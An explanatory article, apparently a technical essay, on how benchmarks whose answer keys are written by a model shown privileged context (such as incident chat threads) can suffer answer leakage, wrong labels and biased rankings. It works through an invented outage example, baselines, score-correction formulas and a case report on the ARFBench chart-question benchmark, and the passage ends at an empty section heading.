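# Benchmark questions labelled by a model with privileged context: answer leakage, cheating baselines and label checks

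## How a model with extra information comes to label benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, used to measure and compare AI models. For some questions, few people can write the key. Questions about the charts that engineers study while a large computer system is failing need experts, who are busy. Some benchmark builders therefore give much of the work to a strong AI model and show it material that the models under test will never get, such as the messages the engineers sent each other while they fixed the failure. The model writes answer choices and proposes the correct one, and people then check its work. Xie, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ARFBench* to turn software failures at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring tools, into questions about charts.

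The extra material can make the key more accurate than one the model could produce from the chart alone. It can also spoil the test, because the key may contain answers that nobody could get from the chart, or traces of the answer may end up in text that every test-taker sees.

### The parts of a question

A multiple-choice question of this sort has four parts: the evidence (here a chart), the question, the choices, and the label, which is the choice scored as correct. The wrong choices are called distractors. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question Q has a set of correct answers A_Q, which is usually large because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. The multiple-choice format offers one answer from that set, a, alongside distractors w₁ to wₙ, none of which are in the set. A response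 is scored as correct only if it is a.

This makes grading easy, since a computer only has to compare letters. But the question writer must ensure that the keyed answer a belongs to A_Q and that no distractor does. Automatic grading cannot detect a mistake in either, because it only checks responses against the key.

### Why expert labels are scarce

A software incident is an unplanned failure or slowdown of a running system. A person labelling a question about one has to know the system, and the record of what happened is usually private. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) report in *CloudIR-Bench* that earlier research on diagnosing incidents from written reports relied entirely on data that companies would not share. Finding the root cause in a report also tends to take an expert, because engineers often leave it implicit.

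Their own public dataset gives an idea of the work involved. They considered nine cloud systems whose operators publish reviews of past incidents. They dropped three because most of the reviews gave too little detail on causes and fixes, and a fourth, Amazon's, because it had published only 17. Two annotators with software engineering expertise then read each full report independently and extracted the passages in which engineers had given the summary, root cause and fix. Their agreement by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.89 to 0.91 for the Microsoft and Google reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 for those of GitHub and Atlassian.

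Datadog faced the same shortage when it needed test cases for an AI agent that investigates incidents. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton reports that labelling by hand used up engineering hours faster than it produced labels. The team therefore had the agent itself propose the root cause, using customers' feedback on its investigation, and people reviewed the proposal. The time needed to validate a label fell by more than 95% in one week. That figure measures only time, and it would be much the same whether reviewers had better-prepared cases or checked them less carefully. Barton also reports comparisons with human judges and a rise of roughly 30% in the quality of the root causes.

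### One invented incident, start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs as three programs, or services, called checkout, cart and search. Each has a fixed allowance of memory, and the computer stops any service that exceeds it and logs an out-of-memory error. A chart plots these errors per minute from 13:00 to 16:00, with one line per service. The checkout line rises above zero at 14:10. The cart line does the same at 14:25, because cart's memory is filling with requests that checkout no longer answers. The search line stays flat.

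The engineers discuss the failure in a chat thread. At 14:31 one writes that cart has been out of memory since 14:25. At 14:38 another replies that cart's problem is only a side effect, and that checkout began failing at 14:10, right after a new release. At 14:50 someone names a large customer whose orders are not going through. At 15:05 they undo the release and the errors stop. This timestamped record of the failure is the incident timeline.

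Months later, a benchmark builder gives the chart and the timeline to an oracle model, which writes choices or labels with access to information withheld from the models under test. The withheld information, here the timeline, is the privileged context. The question is "Which service ran out of memory first, and when?" The oracle model writes five choices (checkout at 14:10, checkout at 14:25, cart at 14:10, cart at 14:25, no service did) and proposes checkout at 14:10 as the answer. This proposed answer is a putative label until a person checks it.

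A reviewer now opens the chart, the thread and the proposed answer. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which is called anchoring, so it matters whether the reviewer works out an answer before looking at the proposal or only asks whether the proposal seems acceptable. This reviewer finds 14:10 on the chart and again in the 14:38 message, and confirms the label.

The models being tested, or candidate models, receive the chart, a short caption ("out-of-memory errors per minute, by service"), the question and the five choices, but not the thread. A candidate that traces both rising lines back to where they leave zero will correctly pick checkout at 14:10. The question is answerable, meaning that candidates can work out the correct answer from what they are shown.

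### Four ways the same question can fail

Suppose the oracle model had taken the 14:31 message at face value and proposed cart at 14:25, and the reviewer had skimmed the thread, found the same message and approved. The label would be false, so every candidate that read the chart correctly would lose the mark, and a candidate that repeated the oracle model's mistake would get it. This error is easy to make with incident threads because engineers often test a guess and drop it during an incident, but the dropped guess stays in the record.

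Suppose the chart instead adds up the errors of all three services in a single line. The label "checkout at 14:10" is still true, and a reviewer who reads the thread will confirm it. But nobody who has only the chart could tell checkout from cart, so the question is unanswerable. Comparing the label with the thread can't reveal this, because that comparison tests only whether the label is true. The reviewer would have to try answering the question from the chart alone, as a candidate does. If nobody does this, the benchmark will count the candidates' wrong guesses as poor chart reading.

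A third version keeps the original chart, but the oracle model writes the caption as "checkout memory errors following the 14:10 release". This gives away the answer, so a candidate can get the mark without looking at the chart. The choices can also leak the answer, for example if only the correct one mentions the release. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right choice without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark for which a model wrote many of the distractors, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Telling a model not to reveal what it knows may not help much. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that instructing models never to mention secret hints they had been given was unsuccessful. Those models were carrying out tasks rather than writing exam questions, but an oracle model also has privileged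 information to withhold. Tran and colleagues dealt with the same problem in human-written incident summaries by deleting sentences that might reveal the cause.

The choice of evidence can also leak the answer, which is easier to miss. Barton's team at first saved only the signals tied to each root cause, and the agent did better on these cases than in real investigations. Barton compares this to an open-book exam with only the relevant pages. When the team rebuilt the cases to include unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. In the invented incident, a builder who knows the answer might leave the search line off the chart because search played no part. The candidate would then have one fewer possible cause to rule out, even if the question's wording didn't reveal the answer.

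Finally, a question can be true, answerable and free of answer leaks but still expose confidential details. A distractor could include the customer named at 14:50, the internal name of a service, or a hint of a security weakness. This harms the company and its customers, and no test score will show it. Removing the details can also break the question. If the builder replaces the service names with codes on the chart but not in the choices, the question becomes unanswerable.

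### Two baselines that both look like cheating

A baseline is a reference score that helps people interpret other scores. Two baselines used with these benchmarks involve something that looks like cheating, and they work in opposite directions.

A privileged baseline gives a model more information than candidates get. In the example, the model would receive the thread along with the chart, find the 14:38 message and answer correctly, perhaps while barely using the chart. This is what Xie and colleagues mean when they write that access to the timeline lets a model "cheat". A high score is expected, and it shows that the key agrees with the thread. Since the key came largely from the thread, this agreement is weak evidence that the key is right and no evidence that the question can be answered from the chart alone.

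A partial-input baseline gives a model only part of what candidates see. Here the model would see the caption, question and choices, but not the chart. A high score means that candidates can earn marks without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. The text may give away the answers, or one answer may be correct much more often than the others. For example, if most incident charts show an anomaly, a model that always answers "yes, there is an anomaly" will be right most of the time.

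A third and much cruder reference point is therefore the frequent-choice baseline, which always gives the most common correct answer in each category of question. If 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, always answering yes scores 85% accuracy. Macro-F1 is harder to inflate this way. It is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model was right when it gave that answer) and recall (how often it gave that answer when it should have). For "yes", precision is 0.85 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.85 × 1 / 1.85, or about 0.92. For "no", F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.46, a fairer score for a model that answers without looking at anything.

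### An oracle can be wrong

An oracle model can be wrong, although the word "oracle" suggests otherwise. Xie and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and changed the model's proposed answers where they thought it necessary. The word is used similarly in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses examples and sends them to an "oracle", often a human annotator, for labelling. According to *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023), most work in that field assumed the oracle was always right. Other work has dropped this assumption, including *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), which covers annotators who make mistakes or refuse to answer.

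A model can have all the relevant evidence and still pick the wrong answer. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) includes an "oracle" test in which a model answering questions about long novels received every official clue paragraph. It got 79% right when the correct answer was option D, but between 22% and 53% when it was A, B or C. When the researchers removed the option list and asked only for a letter, the range narrowed to 47–62%, so much of the unevenness came from how the options were presented. The system was built around a small model, and benchmark builders will normally use a stronger one.

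Abou-Amal, Cohen and colleagues use "oracle" differently in *Introducing ARFBench*. Their "model-expert oracle" is an imaginary judge that looks at one answer from a model and one from a human expert and "perfectly chooses the best answer". Its score is the share of questions that at least one of the two got right. It plays no part in labelling the questions.

### Where "privileged information" comes from

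Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, trace the idea of privileged context to an afterword that Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, wrote for the second edition of an earlier book. There it was called "learning using hidden information". Another early name was "master-class" learning. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013) explains that the name changed to "privileged" because the learner sees the information, but only during training.

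Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that learns to recognise cancer in biopsy images. Ordinary training data are pairs (x, y), an image and its correct classification. Vapnik's version uses triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is a pathologist's written report on the image. The reports are meant to help the program learn from fewer examples, but the finished program must classify from the image alone, since surgeons may need an answer before a pathologist can write a report. To show how much this could help, Vapnik and Izmailov imagine an "Oracle Teacher" who knows how far the best possible rule would miss on each training example. With that knowledge, a bound on the learner's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples. This is roughly the difference between needing 320 examples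 and needing 100,000. They note that real teachers do not have this knowledge.

In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Vapnik and co-authors (2015) then combined the idea with distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Researchers still use "privileged information" in that sense. The term moved into testing more recently. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) credit Vapnik for the term and apply it to models that can see a solution while grading other models' answers.

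In the biopsy example, the correct classification y is part of the data and the report x\* only helps the learner predict it, so a careless report may slow learning but does not change which images show cancer. An oracle model, however, derives the label from the privileged context. If the thread is wrong, or the model misreads it, the mistake enters the answer key and every candidate is scored against it. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), whose question-writing model consults reference documents that candidates cannot see, therefore requires that candidates be able to answer each question without the document and that the document support the answer.

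## What such labels can and cannot measure, in theory

AutoBencher's two requirements, an answerable question and a supported answer, can fail separately. A little notation shows what each failure does to a score.

### Answerability and leakage

For a given question, let X be the evidence that candidates see (in the invented incident, the chart), T the accompanying text (caption, question and choices), Z the privileged context (the thread), Y the true answer and L the label in the key. If someone draws a question at random from a large pool of similar ones, P(y | X, T) is the probability that choice y is true, given this chart and this text. A candidate that knew these probabilities could do no better than to pick the likeliest choice every time. Its expected accuracy is the benchmark's answerability:

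Best(X, T) = E[ max_y P(y | X, T) ]

E stands for the average over questions. Answerability is 1 only if the chart and the text together always determine the answer. A candidate can score above answerability only by luck or with information from elsewhere, such as a public report on the incident in its training data.

The same formula works for other inputs. Best(T) is the highest accuracy possible from the text alone, and Best(X, T, Z) is the highest accuracy possible when the thread is added. Extra input never lowers the highest possible accuracy, because a perfect guesser can ignore it. So Best(T) ≤ Best(X, T) ≤ Best(X, T, Z).

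Leakage is Best(T) minus the frequent-choice baseline, so an imbalance between answers does not count as leakage on its own. The definition is still broad. If a caption reads "disk space used", knowing that disks usually fill slowly helps answer a question about the shape of the line. This counts as leakage even though the question writer did nothing wrong.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so these quantities can't be calculated exactly. If the labels are right, a model's score from text alone is a lower bound on Best(T), apart from chance variation. A low score does not rule out leakage. On ARFBench, GPT-5 without the charts scored below the frequent-choice baseline, but Xie and colleagues calculated that baseline from the answer key, which GPT-5 had never seen.

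### A perfect candidate that scores 84

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with five choices each. The chart is enough to answer 80 of them. The other 20 depend on information found only in the thread, and the chart and text leave all five choices equally likely. A perfect candidate answers the 80 correctly and guesses the rest, so its expected score is 80 + 20 × 1/5 = 84. A model that also has the thread can score 100. The 16-point gap comes from missing evidence, so better chart reading could not close it, although on a leaderboard it would look like room for progress.

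The ceiling depends on how much the chart shows. If it narrows each of the 20 questions to two choices, a perfect candidate can expect 90. A score of 63 is then 70% of the attainable marks, but it would be 75% if the ceiling were 84. Someone has to go through the questions to find out which ceiling applies.

Taking the thread away from the oracle model would not raise a perfect candidate's expected score. Suppose the oracle reads charts perfectly but now has to guess on the 20 thread-only questions. About 16 of its guesses will be false. A perfect candidate that guesses independently will still match about four of the 20 labels, so it will again score about 84, losing as many marks to random false labels as it did to true labels that nobody can work out. The key made without the thread does favour the oracle itself, which would score 100 if it repeated its guesses.

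### What wrong labels do to a score

Now suppose that every question is answerable but 10% of the labels are wrong. A candidate has a true accuracy of 70%, its mistakes are unrelated to the oracle's, and the wrong labels fall evenly on the four wrong choices. The candidate earns a mark when both it and the label are right (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), or when it picks the same wrong choice as the label (0.3 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.0075). Its measured score is 63.75%.

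Most formal work on this problem concerns model judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. A key written by a model is a special case, since marking against it amounts to letting that model decide. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for the measured score p:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true accuracy, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct (0.9 in the example), and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong (0.975). For every candidate whose errors are unrelated to the oracle's, the formula reduces to p = 0.025 + 0.875θ. A perfect candidate scores 90%, and the gaps between these candidates shrink by an eighth, but their ranking stays the same.

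Other work also finds that noise of this kind is fairly harmless. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) uses a similar derivation to show that if two models score equally well on the wrongly labelled items, the gap between them shrinks but its statistical significance stays the same. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It almost perfectly preserved the ranking of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

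A candidate that copies all of the oracle's answers scores 100%, ten points more than the perfect candidate, although its true accuracy is only 90%.

### How shared errors reorder a leaderboard

Real candidates fall between independence and copying. For any of them, the distortion is:

measured − true = P(L wrong) × [ P(candidate picks L | L wrong) − P(candidate picks Y | L wrong) ]

Whether measured scores rank candidates correctly therefore depends on how the candidates answer the wrongly labelled questions. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have wrong labels. Candidate A has a true accuracy of 80% and errors unrelated to the oracle's, so its measured score is 72.5%. Candidate B comes from the same family of models as the oracle. It answers only 75 questions correctly, 74 of them among the 90 with good labels, and on eight of the wrongly labelled questions it gives the same wrong answer as the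 oracle. B's measured score is 74 + 8 = 82%, almost ten points above A's, even though B is less accurate.

Models' errors do overlap in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The paper also tested individual models' answers as the answer key. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially models related to it, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

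A model's labels can even reverse the ranking of candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove this for two-choice questions when every candidate gets right everything the labelling model gets right, and more. Each additional question a candidate gets right then lowers its score, because its answer differs from the wrong label. Suppose the labelling model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A candidate that is right on those 90 and two others agrees with the labels on 98, because it shares eight of the ten mistakes. A candidate that is right on those 90 and seven others agrees on only 93, because it shares three.

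An answer key that agrees closely with the truth can still lead to models being ranked in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's marks match the true marks 90% of the time, a model's score can still be off by ten points in either direction. Without further assumptions, two models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. The best models usually differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

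This is a worst case, and some rankings have held up despite label errors. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a paper on a coding benchmark, cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of image classifiers on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Models changed places only when researchers artificially raised the share of mislabelled images in the test. But those labels did not come from a close relative of the classifiers under test, so rankings may be less stable on a benchmark with a model-written answer key.

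Asking the oracle several times and taking the majority answer does not always make the labels more accurate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show why for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Where a judge is right more than half the time, voting makes it more reliable, but where it is usually wrong, voting makes the error almost certain. Voting can therefore increase or reduce the overall bias.

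### Correcting the scores afterwards

If the error rates are known, Fiedler's formula can be solved for the true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and estimates q₁ and q₀ from a human-labelled sample. For the candidate that measured 63.75%, the correction gives (0.6375 − 0.025) / 0.875 = 70%, which is its true score.

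The correction goes wrong when candidates differ in how much they share the oracle's errors. With the same two error rates, it correctly changes candidate A's score to 80%, but it raises candidate B's from 82% to about 91%, further from its true 75%. The copying candidate's corrected score is 111%.

Fiedler found this failure in real data as well as in simulations. In one comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, correcting both with the same error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Any mismatch in error rates between the models is divided by Youden's J, q₁ + q₀ − 1, when it enters the comparison, so a small J magnifies it. For biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Ameur and colleagues derived the exact size of the bias when error rates measured on one set of AI agents are reused for another.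 In their partly simulated test with four agents, correcting with reused rates never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs.

Correcting for a judge's known tendency, such as favouring long answers, can make its rankings worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the effect of length did this on two datasets where better answers tended to be longer. Telling whether such a tendency is a bias or reflects quality requires knowing the true quality of some of the answers.

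People can supply that knowledge through a random audit, in which they establish the true answers to a random sample of questions. The evaluator subtracts each candidate's score against the key from its true score on that sample, then adds the difference to the candidate's score on the full benchmark. This removes the bias on average, whatever the pattern of errors. In the test by Ameur and colleagues, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points with random audits and 24.5 with the shared correction.

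Suppose a benchmark has several thousand questions and people audit 200 of them. Candidate B's corrected score then has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 6 if the evaluator used only the 200 audited questions. Adding the model's labels therefore improves precision roughly as much as doubling the number of audited questions would. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, no unbiased correction based on a uniform random sample can more than double the effective number of human labels. Answer keys have one advantage over judges that mark free-form responses, because a label checked once can be used to score every candidate.

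This kind of audit finds only false labels. The 20 thread-only questions in the earlier example would pass it, so the ceiling would stay at 84.

### When the oracle also sets the privileged baseline

A privileged baseline is largely circular if it uses the oracle itself, which is the obvious choice because it already has the thread. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same input, it scores 100% against its own labels, whether or not those labels are true. If reviewers have changed six labels out of 100, it scores 94%. That score reflects how often the reviewers disagreed with the oracle, and it would be the same whether all 94 remaining labels were true or 20 of them were false.

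Randomness in the oracle's answers lowers the agreement rate between runs without making it more informative. Suppose that on every question the oracle picks its favourite choice with probability 0.8 and each of the other four with probability 0.05. Two independent runs will agree 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 65% of the time, whether or not the favourite choices are correct.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Silencer*. Averaged over a group of models, a model's answers agree with its own labels at least as often as with labels from a model drawn at random from the group. The two rates are equal only if all the models have identical answer probabilities. In experiments where seven models each wrote a test, models did better on their own tests by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of this advantage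 in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels, and the rest to the topics and wording that each model favoured.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages with little training data, translate them into English, and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. Even when an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked somewhat higher on texts it had written. Reviewers who correct every false label would therefore remove most of the advantage a model has on its own benchmark, but not all.

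Using a different model for the privileged baseline helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the oracle's. Some shared mistakes come from the thread itself, since two unrelated models may both be misled by the engineer's mistaken message of 14:31. Statistical methods that estimate accuracy from the agreement among three judges, without human labels, have the same problem because they assume that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of such a method grew fourfold as the judges' mistakes became more alike, while a 10% human audit stayed accurate. Evidence from outside the thread, such as the system's logs, would be a better check than a second reader of the thread.

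### Reading the three scores together

The privileged, full-input and partial-input scores roughly approximate Best(X, T, Z), Best(X, T) and Best(T), respectively. They are distorted because real models fall short of the best possible accuracy and because the evaluator marks them against L, not Y. The table applies to a partial-input test that withholds the chart, and "baseline" there means the frequent-choice baseline.

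| Privileged | Full input | Text only | Most natural reading | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near baseline | The chart contains the answers, and the model can read them | Whether the model shares the oracle's errors |
| High | Low | Near baseline | The thread supplies something that the model does not get from the chart | Whether the chart lacks the answer or the model reads it badly; whether the labels repeat mistakes in the thread |
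| High | High | High | Candidates can do without the chart | Whether the text leaks answers or background knowledge is enough; whether the model would also succeed by reading the chart |
| High | About the same as text only | Above baseline | The chart adds nothing for this model | Whether the charts are uninformative or the model cannot read them |
| Low | Low | Near baseline | Something is wrong with the labels, or the questions are very hard | Whether the thread settles the answers at all; whether the model gets lost in long threads |
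| Low | High | Near baseline | The thread misleads the model | Whether reviewers corrected labels that the oracle had taken from a mistaken message |

The pattern in the second row is the hardest to interpret, and most benchmark builders will probably encounter it. In the example with the ceiling of 84, a candidate that scores 60 is 40 points behind the privileged model. Sixteen of those points are due to missing evidence and 24 to missing skill, but the same two scores could come from a benchmark where the chart was enough to answer every question. Only reviewers who first try the questions from the chart alone can tell the two cases apart.

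### When the case for privileged labels holds

The case for the method is that the oracle has an easier job than the candidates. Li and colleagues point out that an unaided model cannot write reliable questions beyond its own ability, so its benchmark is little use for testing stronger models. Privileged information lifts this limit, and they got harder questions by using it. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about grading, saying that a model that has the solution doesn't need to solve the problem and only has to compare the candidate's answer with the solution.

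How well this works depends on what the extra information does. The argument is strongest when that information is only a shortcut to an answer the question already determines. For mathematics questions, for example, Li and colleagues let the question-writing model calculate the answers by running Python code, which candidates could not use. A good enough candidate can still work out the answers without the code, so Best(X, T) equals Best(X, T, Z) in the notation above.

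An incident thread can be a shortcut for one question and the only evidence for another. When the question is which service ran out of memory first, the message about 14:10 saves the oracle from tracing the lines on the chart, but a candidate can still trace them. When the question is whether a new release caused the failure, and the chart does not mark releases, only the thread contains the answer. The oracle can answer both questions equally easily, so its confidence does not show whether candidates can answer them from the chart.

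The thread must also be right, and the oracle must read it correctly. The oracle's mistakes do less harm if the candidates don't share them. Privileged context may help here, because a candidate that has never seen the thread can't be misled by a message in it. Errors of this kind should act more like random noise, which narrows the gaps between candidates' scores but keeps their order. Candidates can still share some errors, because engineers often form their wrong guesses by looking at the same charts the candidates see. A model's preference for its own work can also remain. Zhou and colleagues found that giving a grader privileged information reduced its bias towards long answers but not its bias towards its own answers.

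If these conditions hold, fewer human labels may be needed. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge makes only a fraction ε of the candidate's mistakes, a correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε, instead of 2. If a candidate errs on 30% of questions and the thread brings the oracle's error rate down to 5%, ε is 1/6 and the limit is a factor of 12. In their experiments with models from 2024, the reduction mostly stayed below a factor of 2 even when the judge was the stronger model, but those judges had no privileged context.

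Questions that no current model can answer from the chart are the hardest to judge. They may be impossible, or they may be the most valuable part of the benchmark because they leave room to measure progress. Deleting every question that today's models get wrong would remove both kinds. A question is safe to keep once a person or model has derived its label from the chart alone and shown how, since a correct answer without the reasoning could be a lucky guess among five options.

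## Case report: how ARFBench turned incident threads into questions

Xie and colleagues from Datadog and Carnegie Mellon University released ARFBench in April 2026. Its 750 multiple-choice questions are about 142 time series, which are measurements of a system over time, such as errors per minute. The series come from 63 incidents that Datadog's engineers resolved between 7 and 30 March 2025. All the data came from Datadog's internal users and systems, not its customers.

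A time series can have several lines, called channels, such as one per server. About half of the series in ARFBench have more than ten channels, and one has 2,283.

All the questions concern anomalies, which are stretches where a series departs from its normal behaviour. The questions fall into eight categories and three tiers of difficulty. The 111 Tier I questions ask only whether a series contains an anomaly. The 306 Tier II questions ask which channels are anomalous, when the anomaly starts or ends, how large it is, or what type it is. The 333 Tier III questions present two series and ask whether their anomalies are correlated, or whether one is a leading (earlier) or lagging (later) indicator of the other.

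### From a chat thread to a draft question

Datadog's engineers discuss incidents in Slack and paste charts into the thread as they investigate. The pipeline collects these charts, so each chart in ARFBench is one an engineer thought colleagues should see. This keeps the material close to real work, but such charts usually show something wrong. Of the 111 questions about whether there is an anomaly, 94 have the same answer, presumably "yes".

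Each chart comes with a database query, the line of code that fetched its data. The query specifies what to measure, which systems to include and how to combine the figures. It may also contain confidential names, so a model rewrites it as a caption without them. One published caption describes a count of build failures "for a specific event context provider service".

The model that writes the captions receives only the query, not the thread, which guards against answer leakage. In the invented incident, such a model could not have written "following the 14:10 release" unless the query mentioned the release. A query can still hint at the answer, since engineers often write one to check a suspicion. If it covers a single service, that may be the service they suspected.

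Removing names can also remove evidence. If the captions for the checkout and cart series both read "a specific service", a candidate could not infer that cart depends on checkout, or even that they are different services. The caption prompt calls for a generic description of what each service does, which would preserve some of this information. The oracle model receives the original query, so its privileged context includes internal names as well as the thread, and those names may reveal that two series are connected.

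The questions come from templates with fixed wording. The pipeline applies all six single-series templates to every series, and the two paired templates to up to ten random pairs of series from each incident. For 142 series, the single-series templates would produce 852 draft questions. The finished benchmark has only 417 single-series questions, so more than half of the drafts were dropped. Xie and colleagues do not report how many were removed by the model filter and how many by people.

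The oracle receives each draft question along with the query, the time range, the full incident thread and an image of the chart. It returns the answer choices and the proposed label in a single response.

### How the oracle may use the thread

The published version of the oracle's prompt replaces the real incident with a made-up one. The prompt's instructions about the thread differ by category. The table gives the number of questions in each category, calculated from the tier totals and accuracy percentages that Xie and colleagues report.

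| Category | Questions | Answer choices | Instruction about the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 111 | Fixed: yes or no | None, but the worked example uses the thread and the chart |
| Identification | 38 | Combinations of three channel names | None |
| Start time | 56 | Times proposed by the oracle | Build the choices from the chart and time range, not the thread |
| End time | 32 | Times proposed by the oracle | Same as for start time |
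| Magnitude | 76 | Numbers proposed by the oracle | None, but the worked example uses the chart |
| Categorization | 104 | Types of anomaly from a set list | None |
| Correlation | 170 | Fixed | Use the thread's text and timing to find the answer |
| Leading or lagging indicator | 163 | Fixed | Use the thread's text and timestamps, along with the order of events on the charts |

In the three categories with fixed choices, which make up 444 of the 750 questions, the oracle cannot put a hint into the choices. The other categories leave little room for hints because their choices are times, numbers, channel names and types of anomaly, whereas a longer distractor could accidentally mention a release or a customer. The evaluation also shuffles the choices before each question, so their order doesn't reveal the answer.

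For start and end times, the instruction tells the oracle not to copy times from the thread to use as choices, but it doesn't explicitly tell it not to use the thread to decide which choice is correct. The worked example takes the start time from the chart, as a candidate would have to. But the oracle can still see the thread when it picks the label, so keeping the thread from influencing the label depends on the oracle inferring that it should use only the chart.

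For the 333 paired questions, the oracle is supposed to use the thread, and its prompt describes the time an engineer posted each chart as often relevant to which anomaly came first. This evidence is risky because the order of posting reflects how the investigation went, so an oracle that relied on it could reverse cause and effect. Suppose that in the invented incident the engineers had attached a chart of cart's errors to the 14:31 message and one of checkout's errors to the 14:38 message. Cart's chart would come first in the thread, although checkout failed first.

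Candidates get different instructions for the same questions. For leading and lagging indicators, they must use the timing of the anomalies in the images. For correlation, under their prompt, two anomalies are correlated if they have similar trends, a known causal relation or the same root cause. A chart can show similar trends, but the root cause may appear only in the thread, in which case the question resembles the 20 thread-only questions in the earlier example.

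Xie and colleagues reasonably argue for using the thread here, because understanding a series often takes knowledge of the particular system, and the thread also shows how the series relates to others from the same incident. Some of that knowledge is general enough that a well-informed candidate could supply it. For example, an experienced engineer knows that a growing queue often causes a system to start more servers. But a candidate could not be expected to know other facts, such as which of Datadog's services call each other.

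Categorization questions can also penalize a sensible reading of the chart, though less visibly. When a series contains several anomalies, the correct type is generally that of the largest one or the one "most relevant to the incident timeline". Candidates do not see the timeline, and their prompt does not mention this rule. For example, a chart might show a tall spike at noon and a smaller but lasting rise at two o'clock. If the engineers discussed the rise, the answer key could list "level shift", and a candidate that answered "transient spike" would be marked wrong.

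The paper describes an anomaly as something that would lead an expert engineer to investigate, but candidates are also given a different definition, being told only to look for values that differ significantly from what one would otherwise expect. The thread records what the engineers investigated, so it can settle borderline cases that are unclear from the chart.

The worked examples in the printed prompt contain mistakes. The oracle is supposed to include "No Anomaly" among the choices for magnitude, but the example lists only eight numbers. The explanation for the start-time example discusses how long the anomaly lasted, as if written for a different question. The researchers may have introduced these mistakes when they edited the prompt for publication. If the mistakes were also in the prompt the oracle received, it may have copied them, and the reviewers would have had more to correct.

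### What the filter can catch

A model then decides which draft questions to drop. It checks whether the chart shows the whole series and whether the time axis is legible. For start-time and end-time questions, the choices must fall within the period on the chart, and for magnitude questions, they must be on a sensible scale. For questions about a pair of series, the two must overlap in time. The model also drops any question with no answer choices. In one printed example, it should remove a start-time question because every proposed time is outside the chart.

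These checks should catch many mechanical failures. They do not test whether the label is correct, since neither the list of inputs nor the printed examples include it. They also do not test whether the answer can be worked out from the chart, so the version of the invented incident's chart that adds up all three services' errors could pass.

The filter has no criterion for answer leakage either. The prompt's list of criteria ends with an instruction not to remove questions "for any other reason". So even if the model detected that a caption gave away the answer, it would have to keep the question, and only the human reviewers could remove it.

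Xie and colleagues write in the main text that some types of question suit a series better than others, for example because the thread directly mentions what the question asks about, but the printed prompt for the filter has no such criterion. If an earlier version had one, it would have favoured questions that the thread answers, whether or not the chart also answers them.

A comparable dataset, *TelecomTS* (Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues, 2026), does check some of its text for leakage. Feng and colleagues recorded measurements from a 5G phone network in their laboratory. They caused some failures with a radio jammer and added others to the data by computer, so they knew the correct answers from the start. A model then wrote explanations of the answers using troubleshooting tickets that gave each anomaly's type, start and end. To choose among several versions of an explanation, Feng and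 colleagues used an automatic score that took into account whether the text revealed this hidden information. Explanations leave far more room for leaks than a list of times or numbers, but a similar check could be run on ARFBench's captions.

### What the reviewers checked

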